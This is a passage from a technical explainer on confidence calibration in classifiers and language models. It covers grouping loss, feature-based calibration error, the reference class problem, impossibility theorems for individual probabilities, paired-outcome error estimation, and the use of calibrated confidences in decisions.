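| ConvNeXt Large, renditions | 34.8% | 0.029 → 0.000 | 0.055 → 0.060 |
| ViT L-16, renditions | 27.4% | 0.096 → 0.000 | 0.044 → 0.043 |
| AlexNet, renditions | 12.6% | 0.063 → 0.000 | 0.003 → 0.003 |
| ConvNeXt Large, ordinary ImageNet images | 84.1% | 0.015 → 0.000 | 0.002 → 0.002 |
| BART, topics seen in training | 88.2% | 0.026 → 0.000 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
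| BART, new topics | 71.1% | 0.091 → 0.000 | 0.015 → 0.015 |

After recalibration, ConvNeXt Tiny was almost perfectly calibrated on the renditions, but its grouping loss of 0.039 means that its confidence still typically differed from q(x) by about 0.2. It was strongly overconfident on some images and underconfident on others. The type of rendition may be part of the reason, since networks did better than average on sketches, for example, and worse on embroidery and tattoos. AlexNet's low grouping loss is not necessarily a good sign, because a network that is wrong seven times out of eight may have a low q(x) on most images.

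The researchers found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet images and on familiar topics. They conclude that grouping loss is greater when the test data differ from the training data. Further tests with corrupted photographs support this. After recalibration, ConvNeXt Large had a grouping loss of 0.031 when every photograph had artificial snow, and 0.016 when each had one of 19 corruptions chosen at random. But the near-zero results are also lower bounds, so they do not show that confidence was right for each familiar input.

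### Why recalibration does not remove it

Recalibration replaces each confidence with a new number that depends only on the old one. If system A's 0.7 becomes 0.65 or 0.75, it does so for sums and coin tosses alike, and the variance of q(x) among them stays the same. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that grouping loss does not change if recalibration is perfect or if it keeps different confidences different. (The small changes in the table also reflect errors in the estimates.)

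Recalibration can even increase grouping loss. If it merges two confidences, the new grouping loss is the old one plus the variance in conditional accuracy among the merged answers. For example, replacing system B's confidences of 1.0 and 0.625 with 0.7 would turn it into system A and raise its grouping loss from 0.0375 to 0.06, though it would still be perfectly calibrated. Isotonic regression can merge confidences this way because its curve may have flat stretches.

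Reducing grouping loss requires information beyond the confidence. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proposes reusing the estimator's regions and replacing each input's confidence with the accuracy on inputs in the same region that had the same original confidence. With the two imperfect regions above, system A's confidence would be 0.875 or 0.583 instead of 0.7. Its grouping loss would fall from 0.06 to 0.04, and it would remain calibrated.

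Smaller regions would reduce the loss further, but they leave fewer examples for estimating each region's accuracy. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) describes the same trade-off for decision trees, where smaller groups tend to lower the grouping loss but raise the calibration loss. In the paper's example, a tree that puts all inputs in one group has no calibration loss but a grouping loss of 0.15.

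### Errors along a single feature

A simpler check is to choose a feature, such as a person's age, and compare average confidence with accuracy at each value. *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Kelly and Smyth, 2022) calls the average gap the variable-based calibration error (VECE). It is calculated like ECE, except that answers are binned by the feature instead of by confidence.

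One example is a neural network that predicts cardiovascular disease. After recalibration, it had an ECE of only 0.74% on 15,000 test patients, and its reliability diagram was almost exactly on the diagonal. But the network was underconfident by five percentage points or more for younger patients and significantly overconfident for older ones. Its VECE for age was 2.04%.

The difference was larger for a network that used 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Before recalibration, the network was overconfident at every age, and both ECE and VECE were 20.67%. Recalibration reduced ECE to 1.65%, but the VECE for age was still 9.59%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 23 percentage points at the worst age. The network made far more errors on people around 50 than on younger or older people, but its confidence hardly varied with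 age. When Kelly and Smyth recalibrated separately for different age ranges, VECE fell to 2.11% and ECE stayed at 1.64%.

ECE and VECE were equal at first because the errors all had the same sign, so none cancelled and both measures equalled the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. Once recalibration has removed the overall bias, the remaining errors go in both directions and ECE can miss them. Kelly and Smyth prove that with two classes, VECE can be as high as 25% when ECE is 0. For example, a classifier might assign 75% confidence to every prediction but be right for everyone under 40 and for half of everyone else, with equal numbers in each group. As the number of classes grows, the largest possible gap approaches 50%.

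Some features show only small gaps. For a language model that judged whether Yelp reviews were positive, the VECE for review length was 0.37% after recalibration, lower than the model's ECE of 1.73%. As with grouping loss, a low VECE does not rule out errors, because they can cancel out among people of the same age, as they can among answers with the same confidence.

### Grouping loss in large language models

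*Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of grouping loss in models that generate text. Its roughly 30,000 questions came from a knowledge base and covered people's birth years, business founders and the composers of pieces of music. The models tested were LLaMA, Mistral and Mixtral, which are small or old by current standards. Confidence came either from the model's own stated probability or from SelfCheckGPT, which asks the same question several times and measures how well the answers agree.

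For Mistral's answers about birth dates, the agreement scores were close to the diagonal overall. Calibration was also satisfactory for answers about Americans and French people, but very poor for answers about almost all Indian and Chinese people. The estimated grouping loss was still only 0.002. This estimate is a lower bound and an average over all the questions, so a serious error that affects a small group may barely change it.

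Chen and colleagues then compared ordinary recalibration with "reconfidencing", which uses a decision tree to sort questions into eight groups by the model's internal representation of them, and gives each group its own recalibration curve. The table shows the estimated grouping loss for the questions about composers, on Brier's original 0-to-2 scale.

| Model and source of confidence | Original | After recalibration | After reconfidencing |
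|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, stated probability | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.009 |
| LLaMA-7B, agreement between answers | 0.047 | 0.088 | 0.009 |
| Mistral-7B, agreement between answers | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.000 |

Ordinary recalibration reduced calibration loss to 0.002 or less in all three cases, but it left grouping loss about the same or made it worse. Reconfidencing removed most of the grouping loss, though the final figures probably somewhat understate what remained. Both the correction and the measurement used a tree built from the same kind of internal representation, so differences that such trees cannot find would not be counted. Reconfidencing also had no advantage on open-ended questions, such as why the sky is blue.

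*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) looks for the errors without dividing the inputs into separate regions. It trains a small network to place two inputs close together if the model's confidence is too high for both or too low for both, then averages the error in each neighbourhood. A penalty keeps the neighbourhoods from becoming so small that their averages reflect only chance. In a simulation with one overconfident cluster, one underconfident cluster and one accurate cluster, the reliability diagram looked nearly perfect, but the estimated errors had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones. Across twelve language models and four benchmarks, the errors often varied with the type of input, although some models' confidence was wrong by a similar amount everywhere.

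The text a model writes before its answer can also separate inputs with equal confidence. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) examines answers with 90–100% confidence in six subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. In every subject, the confidence was too high when the model's written reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low when it did not.

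Some of the loss arises because language models state only a few different confidences. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) calls stated confidence a "lossy channel" because many internal states can lead to the same number. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) measured the effect with Murphy's decomposition. It compared three sources of confidence on 842 questions put to Qwen2.5 models: the model's stated confidence, a classifier applied to its internal activity (a "probe"), and agreement between ten sampled answers.

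| Source of confidence | ECE | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement between answers | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best ECE but the worst Brier score, and it mostly stayed near the overall success rate of 28%. Agreement between answers was less well calibrated, but it had about twice the resolution and so a better Brier score. If all three sources refer to the same answers, stated confidence had about 0.032 more grouping loss than agreement, which is the difference in their resolution. An evaluator who chose by ECE would have picked the source with the most grouping loss.

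## Does a single input have a correctness probability, and can it be checked?

Grouping loss depends on how q(x) varies among inputs with the same confidence, so it is defined only if each input has a q(x). The value was obvious for each question in the example of sums and coin tosses, but it is not obvious for most real questions, partly because "the probability that this answer is correct" has more than one meaning.

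### Chance in the world, in the system or in the evidence

Suppose someone asks a language model for the 5,641st digit of π, and the model answers "7" with 70% confidence.

On what could be called the outcome reading, q(x) describes chance in the world. Today's weather may not settle whether it rains tomorrow, so a forecast of rain can have a chance between 0 and 1 of coming true. But the digits of π are fixed, and so is the model's answer once it has given it. If the model answers "7" for one of those digits, the answer is either right or wrong, so q(x) is 1 or 0 and a confidence of 70% cannot match it. The same is true of most exam questions and of whether a patient already has a disease.

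On the sampling reading, q(x) is the share of runs in which the model gives the right digit. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the model may answer "7" in one run and "4" in the next. Anyone with an answer key can measure this share for a single question, and after 1,000 runs the observed share will usually be within three percentage points of the true one. But this share measures how reliably the model answers the question, not whether the "7" a particular user received is correct.

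On the evidence reading, q(x) describes what someone knows. A person who knows only that the digit is one of ten might give "7" a 10% chance, and a person with a table of digits would give it 0% or 100%. Neither is mistaken. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014), a survey of what probability can mean for a single case, quotes President Barack Obama's remark that the raid on Osama bin Laden was "still a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden was either there or not, so the 55% makes sense only as a judgement of the evidence. For a fixed answer to a settled question, this is the only one of the readings that allows a number between 0 and 1.

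Mixing up the readings leads to mistakes. Dawid criticises violence-risk researchers for putting a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 99% around a card player's 75% chance of winning a single deal. The player's success rate on one deal can only be 0% or 100%, and Dawid argues that no confidence interval usefully describes that variation.

### The reference class problem

Dawid also cites interviews in five cities about the meaning of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Some people in New York and Berlin thought it meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Athens said that if we had 100 lives, it would rain tomorrow in 30 of them. The standard meteorological meaning is that when the weather is like today's, it rains the next day three times out of ten.

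This definition leaves open which days count as like today. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the difficulty in 1949, in a passage quoted in *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014): "An individual thing or event may be incorporated in many reference classes". The probability can differ from one class to another.

In Dawid's example, a student called Karl is about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be his failure rate in other subjects, the failure rate of other students in statistics, or his own failure rate over many attempts at this exam. These rates might be 10%, 40% and 25%. Each is a reasonable figure for someone who knows nothing else, and there is no obvious way to combine them.

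Even the rate over Karl's own attempts may be the wrong probability for a single attempt. Suppose each failure makes him less confident and so more likely to fail again, while each pass has the opposite effect. Dawid models this with an urn that starts with one red and one green ball. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The chance of red on the first draw is 1/2, but the long-run share of red draws can be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the early draws.

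Narrowing the class does not settle what probability an individual case has. An insurer who wants to know the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year can look at people of his age and sex, then at those who also smoke, drink and exercise as much as he does. Each added detail shrinks the group, until only Sam is left. Dawid sees little evidence that the death rate would settle at a stable value as the group shrinks. With enough detail it might reach 0 or 1, as it might for a coin toss caught on film.

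People treat group figures as individual ones. When Angelina Jolie explained her double mastectomy in 2013, she wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, and that the risk differs for each woman. Dawid traces the figure to a genetics company's website, which gave a risk of "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in either of two genes.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects versions of all the main theories of probability, including those that define it as a frequency, a physical tendency or a degree of belief. Some versions avoid the problem, but Hájek calls these "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions.

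Philosophers and statisticians have replied in several ways:

- **Accept that the probability is relative.** Dawid considers forecasts that use a given body of information and stay calibrated on every subset of cases that this information can pick out. Any two sets of forecasts that pass this test must agree in the long run. The information therefore fixes the probabilities, but only in the limit, since changing the forecasts for any finite number of people would not affect the result. Dawid denies that objective individual risks exist at all.
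- **Treat the probability as a degree of belief.** *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) objects that this only moves the problem, because one still has to decide which facts should constrain the belief.
- **Appeal to causes.** *The propensity theory* (2007) claims to solve the problem by restating physical tendencies in terms of Judea Pearl's theory of causality. Such an account could say what the number is, but an evaluator would still need a way to check it.
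- **Give up on the single case.** *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions at once, though they cannot solve it for one individual.

In practice, q(x) has a definite meaning only after someone decides what x includes, such as the full text of a question or everything in a patient's file. Whether data could show that a system's confidence differs from q(x) is a separate question.

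### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a system gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. In a uniform world, every input has q = 0.7. In a split world, 70% of inputs have q = 1 and the other 30% have q = 0, with the values assigned at random beforehand. The system is perfectly calibrated in both worlds. Its confidence equals q for every input in the uniform world but for none in the split world, where the average gap between confidence and q is 0.42, the largest possible for a calibrated system with this confidence.

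A tester draws inputs at random, never the same one twice, and records each input and whether the answer was correct. In the uniform world, the chance of the sequence right, right, wrong is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. In the split world, each of the first two inputs has a 70% chance of being one that the system always gets right, and the third has a 30% chance of being one that it always gets wrong, so the chance of the sequence is again 0.147. The same calculation works for every sequence, so the two worlds produce identical data and no test can distinguish them.

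A tester could find the difference between the sums and the coin tosses by looking at the questions, but here nothing about an input indicates its value. If there were a pattern, Perez-Lebel and colleagues' decision tree might find it, but failing to find one would not establish that we are in the uniform world.

Sorting the inputs by whether the answer was right does not help either. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and a forecaster who knows this guesses heads on 100 flips with 80% confidence. About 80 guesses are right. If someone later calls the flips guessed correctly "easy" and the rest "hard", the forecaster looks underconfident on the easy flips, where every guess was right, and overconfident on the hard ones, where every guess was wrong. Nobody could have known in advance which flips would fall in which group. Sorting by outcome makes any record look like the split world.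 Sorting by something known beforehand, as Kelly and Smyth did with age, avoids this problem.

Asking many forecasters the same question still gives only one outcome to check their confidence against. If 1,000 people answer a quiz question with the same racehorse, each with 30% confidence, and that answer is correct, they will all look underconfident based on that one outcome.

### What the impossibility results prove

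Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, turned the argument about the two worlds into a theorem. The theorem covers methods that take any number of inputs, each with one yes-or-no outcome, and give an interval for q(x) at a new input. Whatever process generates the data, the interval must contain q(x) at least 90% of the time. This requirement is fairly weak because it only has to hold on average over new inputs.

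Barber proved that if no input has a positive probability of appearing, so that repeats practically never happen, the interval must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. For the uniform world, the proof goes roughly like this:

1. Make a very long list of M inputs and give each a fixed value, 1 with a chance of 70% and 0 otherwise. This is a split world.
2. Draw n inputs from the list. The chance that any input comes up twice is at most about n²/M, or 0.001 for 1,000 draws from a billion inputs. Without repeats, the data look exactly like data from the uniform world.
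3. The method must also work for the list, where q(x) is the fixed value. Its intervals must therefore contain that value, a 0 or a 1, at least 90% of the time.
4. The method cannot tell which world it is in, so it must give equally wide intervals in the uniform world.

It follows that the intervals have a minimum average length, which does not shrink with more data. If q(x) is the same for every input, Barber's formula gives these minimums for 90% intervals:

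| q(x) for every input | Minimum average length |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 |

A method could ignore the data and return the interval from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and an empty interval the tenth time. Its average interval length would be 0.9. At q = 0.7, even unlimited data can reduce that length only slightly. The intervals can be short when q is close to 0 or 1, because an average that extreme leaves little room for variation.

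The theorem allows a system's estimates of q(x) to be excellent, but nobody can certify that they are without an assumption that is usually hard to verify, such as that similar inputs have similar probabilities. Barber notes that under an assumption of this kind, the error of a standard method that averages over neighbouring inputs shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the number of data points and d is the number of features. Halving the error takes 8 times as much data with one feature and about 4,000 times as much with ten.

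Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, proved a similar result for forecasts of quantities such as crime rates. Individual calibration requires that for every single input, the true value fall below the forecast's 10% point 10% of the time, below its median half the time, and so on. A deterministic forecaster, which always gives the same forecast for the same input, can achieve this only by stating exactly the right distribution. If such a forecaster ever passes a yes-or-no test based on a finite data set, there is another possible distribution of the data under which it passes at least as often but is badly miscalibrated for practically every input. As in Barber's theorem, the result assumes that no single input has a positive probability. It also means that no training method can guarantee an individually calibrated deterministic forecaster.

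### What randomised forecasts buy

Zhao and colleagues get around the problem by randomising the forecast. Suppose a customer's true credit score is 600. A forecaster that always centres its forecast on 650 is too high for this customer every time. A randomised forecaster first draws a number between 0 and 1 and shifts its forecast accordingly. If it draws 0.3, the true score should fall at the 30th percentile of its forecast, and if it draws 0.8, at the 80th. Over many draws, the forecast for this customer is too high as often as it is too low.

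A tester can check this with one outcome per input, because the randomness now comes from the forecaster's own draw, which the tester can see. A forecaster that passes is also approximately calibrated within every sufficiently large group, including groups nobody thought of in advance. On data about crime in US communities, forecasters trained this way were better calibrated on the worst-calibrated 20% of the test data than forecasters trained in the usual way. Ordinary recalibration improved overall calibration but not calibration within the worst group.

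The method also protects against people who exploit forecasting errors. In one example, a bank uses forecasts of creditworthiness to approve loans. Ordinary calibration guarantees that at most 25% of approvals go to unqualified customers, but only if the applicants are typical of the population. The guarantee fails if the people who apply are those whose scores the bank overestimates. With individual calibration, the guarantee holds whoever applies. In simulations, the randomised forecasters did much better than ordinary ones when customers exploited the bank's mistakes, but worse when customers applied at random.

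This property trades off against precision. A forecaster that draws 0.3 can pass trivially with a forecast so wide that every plausible score lies near its 30% point. Zhao and colleagues therefore also train for narrow forecasts and accept a compromise between the two. The method works best when the input almost determines the outcome, and the property no longer holds if a user averages several forecasts for the same input. The guarantee holds over the forecaster's random draws, so any one forecast need not be the true distribution for its input.

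### What a second outcome adds

The uniform and split worlds are easy to distinguish if each input can produce two independent outcomes. The two outcomes always agree in the split world, but only 58% of the time in the uniform world, since 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

More generally, the chance that both outcomes are correct is the average of q². Subtracting the square of the average q gives the variance of q. The table also includes system A's questions, with a new coin toss for each outcome.

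| Inputs | Chance that both outcomes are correct | Chance that the second is correct if the first was | Variance of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform world | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 40% sums, 60% coin tosses | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Split world | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

An evaluator can also measure the error of the stated confidence c directly. If y₁ and y₂ are two outcomes for the same input, the product (y₁ − c)(y₂ − c) averages exactly (q − c)², because the chance variations in the two outcomes are independent and cancel. A single outcome isn't enough, because (y − c)² averages (q − c)² plus the irreducible part q(1 − q). The product method doesn't need decision trees, assumptions about patterns, or a calibrated system. With 1,000 pairs from the uniform world, chance would typically move the estimate by less than 0.01, so the estimate would be precise enough to rule out system A's 0.06.

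Johnson and colleagues use pairs to make a model estimate its own error. They train it to predict two independent answers to the same input, such as labels from two people, and let it see the first answer while it predicts the second. A model that already knows the true probabilities gains nothing from the first answer, while a model that is missing something can improve its guess. The researchers call this "cheating", and the amount of it measures what the model does not know. If p(y) is the probability the model gives to an answer y, and p(y | y) is the probability it gives to the same answer after seeing it once, the estimated squared error is

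V = p(y) · (p(y | y) − p(y)).

For the sums and coin tosses, V is 0.7 × (0.786 − 0.7) = 0.06, as in the table. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, V equals the average squared gap between p(y) and the true probability among inputs that the model treats alike. At least 95% of those inputs then have a true probability within √(V/0.05) of the prediction. If the model predicts a 50% chance of heads and V = 0.0005, that range is 40% to 60%. If V = 0.06, the range includes every probability from 0% to 100%.

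They also show that Barber's theorem no longer applies. With a separate set of paired yes-or-no outcomes, they can correct a badly calibrated model's error estimates and obtain valid intervals without assumptions about the data. They demonstrated this with a million pairs.

### How well pair prediction works

The method was tested on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs. More than 50 people labeled each photograph, so the share of people who would choose each label is known fairly well. The task was to predict those shares. A harder version added more categories and scrambled the middle of each picture. The table compares each method's estimate of the squared error with the actual squared error, summed over the labels.

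| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated error, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair prediction (better of two networks) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Disagreement among eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Assuming each image has only one possible label | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |

Pair prediction's estimate was close to the actual error both times. The eight networks' disagreement stayed the same although their actual error nearly tripled. Their ordinary calibration error was 0.03 on both versions, so it didn't show the increase either. The last method treats all uncertainty as the model's ignorance, as it would be in the split world, and greatly overestimates the error.

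In another experiment, a small language model learned to make true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". The researchers measured its confidence in a statement y by the ratio p(y) / p(y | y), which removes the uncertainty about which of many true statements to make and leaves the uncertainty about the digit. For the 2,506th digit, which the model had not learned, the ratio was 0.53 for the statement that the digit was even and 0.09 for the statement that it was spelled S-E-V-E-N. These are close to 0.5 and 0.1, the probabilities that someone who knew nothing about the digit should give. Filtering answers by this ratio let through no more false statements than other common filters, and often fewer.

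The ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. In rare cases it was above 10,000, usually when the first answer was garbled. On the photographs, some networks estimated negative variances until the researchers added a penalty during training. The guarantees also hold only on average over inputs, so the interval for a particular input may not contain the true probability.

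The greater difficulty is getting a second outcome for the same input. Several people can label the same photograph, but tomorrow's weather and a patient's next year each happen only once. If the question is settled and the answer is fixed, grading the answer again gives the same result. Asking the model again produces a new answer, which is evidence about q(x) only if q(x) is read as a probability over the model's sampled answers.

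## What can a user safely conclude from a calibrated confidence?

People who make the same kind of decision many times often don't need the probability that each answer is correct, because the average is enough. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* describes two guarantees for anyone who acts on calibrated confidences as if they were true probabilities. The first, "No surprises", is that their average loss will match what they calculate from the confidences. The second, "No regrets", is that no other way of using the confidences would give a lower average loss.

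### Calculating losses without labels

The first guarantee lets a user estimate losses before anyone has checked an answer. The expected loss on an answer with confidence c is

c × (loss if correct) + (1 − c) × (loss if wrong),

and the user averages this over all the answers. The essay from ICLR Blogposts gives the example of an image classifier with 60% confidence on half of its images and 40% on the other half. If it is calibrated, its accuracy must be 50%. The user can work this out without a single label, and might decide that the classifier is not good enough to deploy.

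Differences in q(x) among inputs with the same confidence do not affect this estimate, because the total loss depends only on how many answers are correct. They matter if some mistakes do more harm than others. For example, if a system's errors at 95% confidence fall mostly on the sickest patients, the formula will underestimate the harm.

### Acting on the stated number

Gopalan and Hu illustrate the second guarantee with an umbrella. They assign a loss of 0.1 to carrying it on a dry day and 0.9 to being without it on a rainy day. If the chance of rain is p, the average loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9 × p without it, so it is worth carrying when p is at least 10%. If the forecast is calibrated and the user knows nothing else about the day, the best policy is to carry the umbrella when the forecast is at least 10%, even if the forecast is not the true chance of rain on any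 single day.

If a forecast is calibrated, trusting it is the best policy for a user who has only the forecast to go on, whatever the costs. The user cannot distinguish between days with the same forecast c, so they must treat those days alike. It rains on a share c of them, so the best action for the group is the one that would be best if each day had a chance c of rain. Conversely, if trusting the forecast is the best policy whatever the costs, the forecast must be calibrated.

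A bank can use calibrated default probabilities to set a cut-off for loans before any borrower has defaulted. If the probabilities are too high, the bank will turn away profitable customers. If they are too low, it will make loans that lose money on average.

Real systems are only roughly calibrated, but a user who trusts their confidences loses little if the calibration error is small. When payoffs range from 0 to 1, Gopalan and Hu show that this user loses at most twice the true ECE per decision, compared with the best use of the same confidences. Suppose a forecaster always gives a 50% chance to an event that happens 51% of the time, so the ECE is 0.01. A user who trusts the forecast thinks both sides of an even bet are equally good, so they might bet against the event and win 49% of the time instead of 51%. The loss is 0.02, twice the ECE.

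The strict guarantee is difficult to verify from data. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread between 1/3 and 2/3, with no two the same. Each forecast has only one outcome in the test data, so with hindsight a user could have chosen the ideal response to each. Trusting the forecaster therefore appears to cause avoidable losses, however large the sample. If users round the forecasts before acting on them, a tester sees many outcomes for each rounded value, and these apparent losses shrink as the sample grows.

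### Schervish's theorem

In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld reports a theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish that replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency of the event makes a miscalibrated forecaster perform better over the same decisions. Gopalan and Hu prove a modern version using the same argument as in the umbrella example.

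For example, suppose users lose 0.9 if it rains and they have no umbrella, and 0.1 if they carry one on a dry day, so they carry one when the forecast is above 10%. If it rains on 20% of the days when a forecaster says 5%, users who trust the forecast leave their umbrellas at home and lose an average of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 per day. With the recalibrated forecast of 20%, they carry umbrellas and lose 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the forecaster had said 30% on those days, recalibration would have made no difference, because these users would carry umbrellas at either 30% or 20%. Recalibration never makes the average result over these decisions worse, but it improves it only if it changes what someone does.

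Seidenfeld questioned the theorem's practical value. The frequencies for a set of decisions are available only once the outcomes are known, which is too late to change those decisions. Applying them to new decisions assumes that the forecaster will make the same errors again. Seidenfeld also warned that a calibration curve from a set of test questions is useless unless one considers how the questions are connected. For instance, a single mistake about Sydney's population could lead someone to answer ten questions comparing Sydney with other cities incorrectly.

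### Choosing which answers to trust

Guo and colleagues wanted a diagnosis system to hand patients to a doctor when its confidence was low. This requires discrimination as well as calibration. The essay from ICLR Blogposts shows why, using several versions of an image classifier that is right 50% of the time. One version gives every image a confidence of 0.5. Each of the others gives one confidence to half of the images and a different confidence to the rest. The classifier abstains when its confidence is below a threshold.

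| Confidence on each half | Accuracy on each half | Calibrated | Threshold | Accuracy on the answers it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 60% and 40% | Yes | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 throughout | 50% overall | Yes | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% and 20% | Yes | 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 80% and 20% | No | 0.8 | 80% |

The first three versions are all perfectly calibrated, but abstaining below a confidence threshold raises accuracy by 10 percentage points for one and by 30 for another. It doesn't help the version that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5. That version is a base-rate forecaster, so a threshold can only keep all of its answers or none.

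The last version is badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.3, but it separates correct answers from incorrect ones as well as the third version does. A user who wanted 80% accuracy and trusted its confidences would keep every answer, because 0.9 and 0.7 average 0.8, but only 50% of them would be right. To find the right threshold, the user needs labels from a validation set, which would show that only the answers at 0.9 are accurate enough.

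*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* proves a general version of this. If accuracy never falls as confidence rises, moving the threshold works as well as recalibrating the confidences. Both methods require the same labels. Calibration therefore saves users from collecting their own labels, but it does not improve the best result they can get from a given ranking of the answers.

### How much hidden differences cost

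Grouping loss affects a decision only when the best action differs between inputs with the same confidence. Suppose a user gains 1 for accepting a correct answer, loses 1.5 for accepting a wrong one and gets 0 for rejecting an answer. Accepting an answer then has a positive expected gain if the answer has more than a 60% chance of being correct. System A gives a confidence of 0.7 on all 400 sums and 600 coin tosses, so the user accepts every answer and gains 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25 per question. This is the gain expected from a confidence of 0.7, and no rule based on the confidence alone does better. But a user who accepted only the sums would gain 0.40 per question.

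*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* gives limits for this missed gain. Let V be the variance of q(x) at confidence c, and let t be the threshold, with c at or above t. Let S be the benefit of accepting a correct answer instead of rejecting it, plus the benefit of rejecting a wrong one instead of accepting it. The missed gain is at least

S × (V − (1 − c)(c − t)), or 0 if this is negative,

and at most

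½ S × (√(V + (c − t)²) − (c − t)).

For system A, V is 0.06 and S is 2.5, so the missed gain must be between 0.075 and 0.206 per question, and it is actually 0.15. When c equals t, the lower limit is S × V, so any grouping loss at the threshold means some gain is missed. Further from the threshold, inputs can vary more without changing the best decision for any of them.

The researchers tested these ideas on hate-speech detection, with six pre-trained models and 14 data sets. More advanced recalibration methods did not improve decisions more than isotonic regression, which was also the fastest. Methods that used the text as well as the confidence, such as further training, improved decisions more, though one of them took about ten million times the computing time of isotonic regression. ECE predicted poorly how much recalibration would help, because a confidence can be wrong and still be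 on the correct side of the threshold.

### When the user knows more about the case

The user who accepts only the answers to the sums has read the questions as well as the confidences. Doctors often have information beyond a prediction too, because they have talked to the patient. Jessica Hullman, in a 2024 post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, points out that calibration is enough for good decisions only if the decision-maker has no information besides the prediction. If human experts never had other information, there would be little reason to have them make the decision.

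When a user has extra information, a higher confidence can even mean a lower probability that the prediction is correct. In the table below, an AI system gives its confidence that a patient will benefit from a treatment, and the doctor has a separate opinion. Each cell describes a quarter of the patients.

| Doctor's own opinion | Patients who benefit, AI confidence 40% | Patients who benefit, AI confidence 60% |
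|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to benefit | 0% | 70% |
| Likely to benefit | 80% | 50% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, because each column averages to the stated confidence. The doctor's opinion is also informative, since 65% of patients benefit when the doctor expects them to, compared with 35% when the doctor doesn't. Suppose treatment is worthwhile if the chance of benefit is at least 55%. Someone who saw only the AI's confidence would be right to treat at 60% and not at 40%. But when the doctor expects a benefit, it is best to treat at 40% and not at 60%.

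In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that a rational user never becomes less willing to act when either their own confidence or the AI's rises. They prove that in infinitely many situations, every such user makes suboptimal decisions with a perfectly calibrated AI. This can happen even if the AI gives the true probability based on everything it can observe, because the user may have observed something else.

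The problem disappears if the chance of benefit never falls when either the doctor's or the AI's confidence rises, a property called alignment. One way to achieve this is to calibrate the AI's confidence separately at each level of the doctor's confidence. Results from four tasks suggested that people made better decisions when their confidence and the AI's were more closely aligned. According to *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026), alignment also makes the best policy easier to learn. In general, users' losses while learning grow with the number of different confidence values the AI uses, but they need not grow this way under perfect alignment.

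Calibrating both the human and the AI does not solve the problem either. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) examines fixed rules that turn two calibrated forecasts into one yes-or-no answer, such as averaging them or following the more confident forecaster. Unless a rule essentially always follows the same forecaster, it will be less accurate in some situations than either forecaster alone. For example, an AI might give 1,000 patients a 95% chance of having a disease, and the doctor might disagree about 50 of them. Those could be exactly the 50 who do not have it, and following the AI would then be wrong in every case where the two disagreed. The exception is a calibrated forecast of exactly 0% or 100%, which no further information can change.

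### Answering for a single decision

Suppose a calibrated system is 95% confident that each of 1,000 patients can safely go home. A hospital that discharges them all can expect about 50 mistakes and plan for them. But by the limit derived earlier, up to 100 of these patients could have only a 50% chance of being safe at home. A doctor discharging one patient cannot tell from the confidence whether that patient is among the 100. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) warns against treating a correct estimate of average loss as a guarantee about individual decisions.

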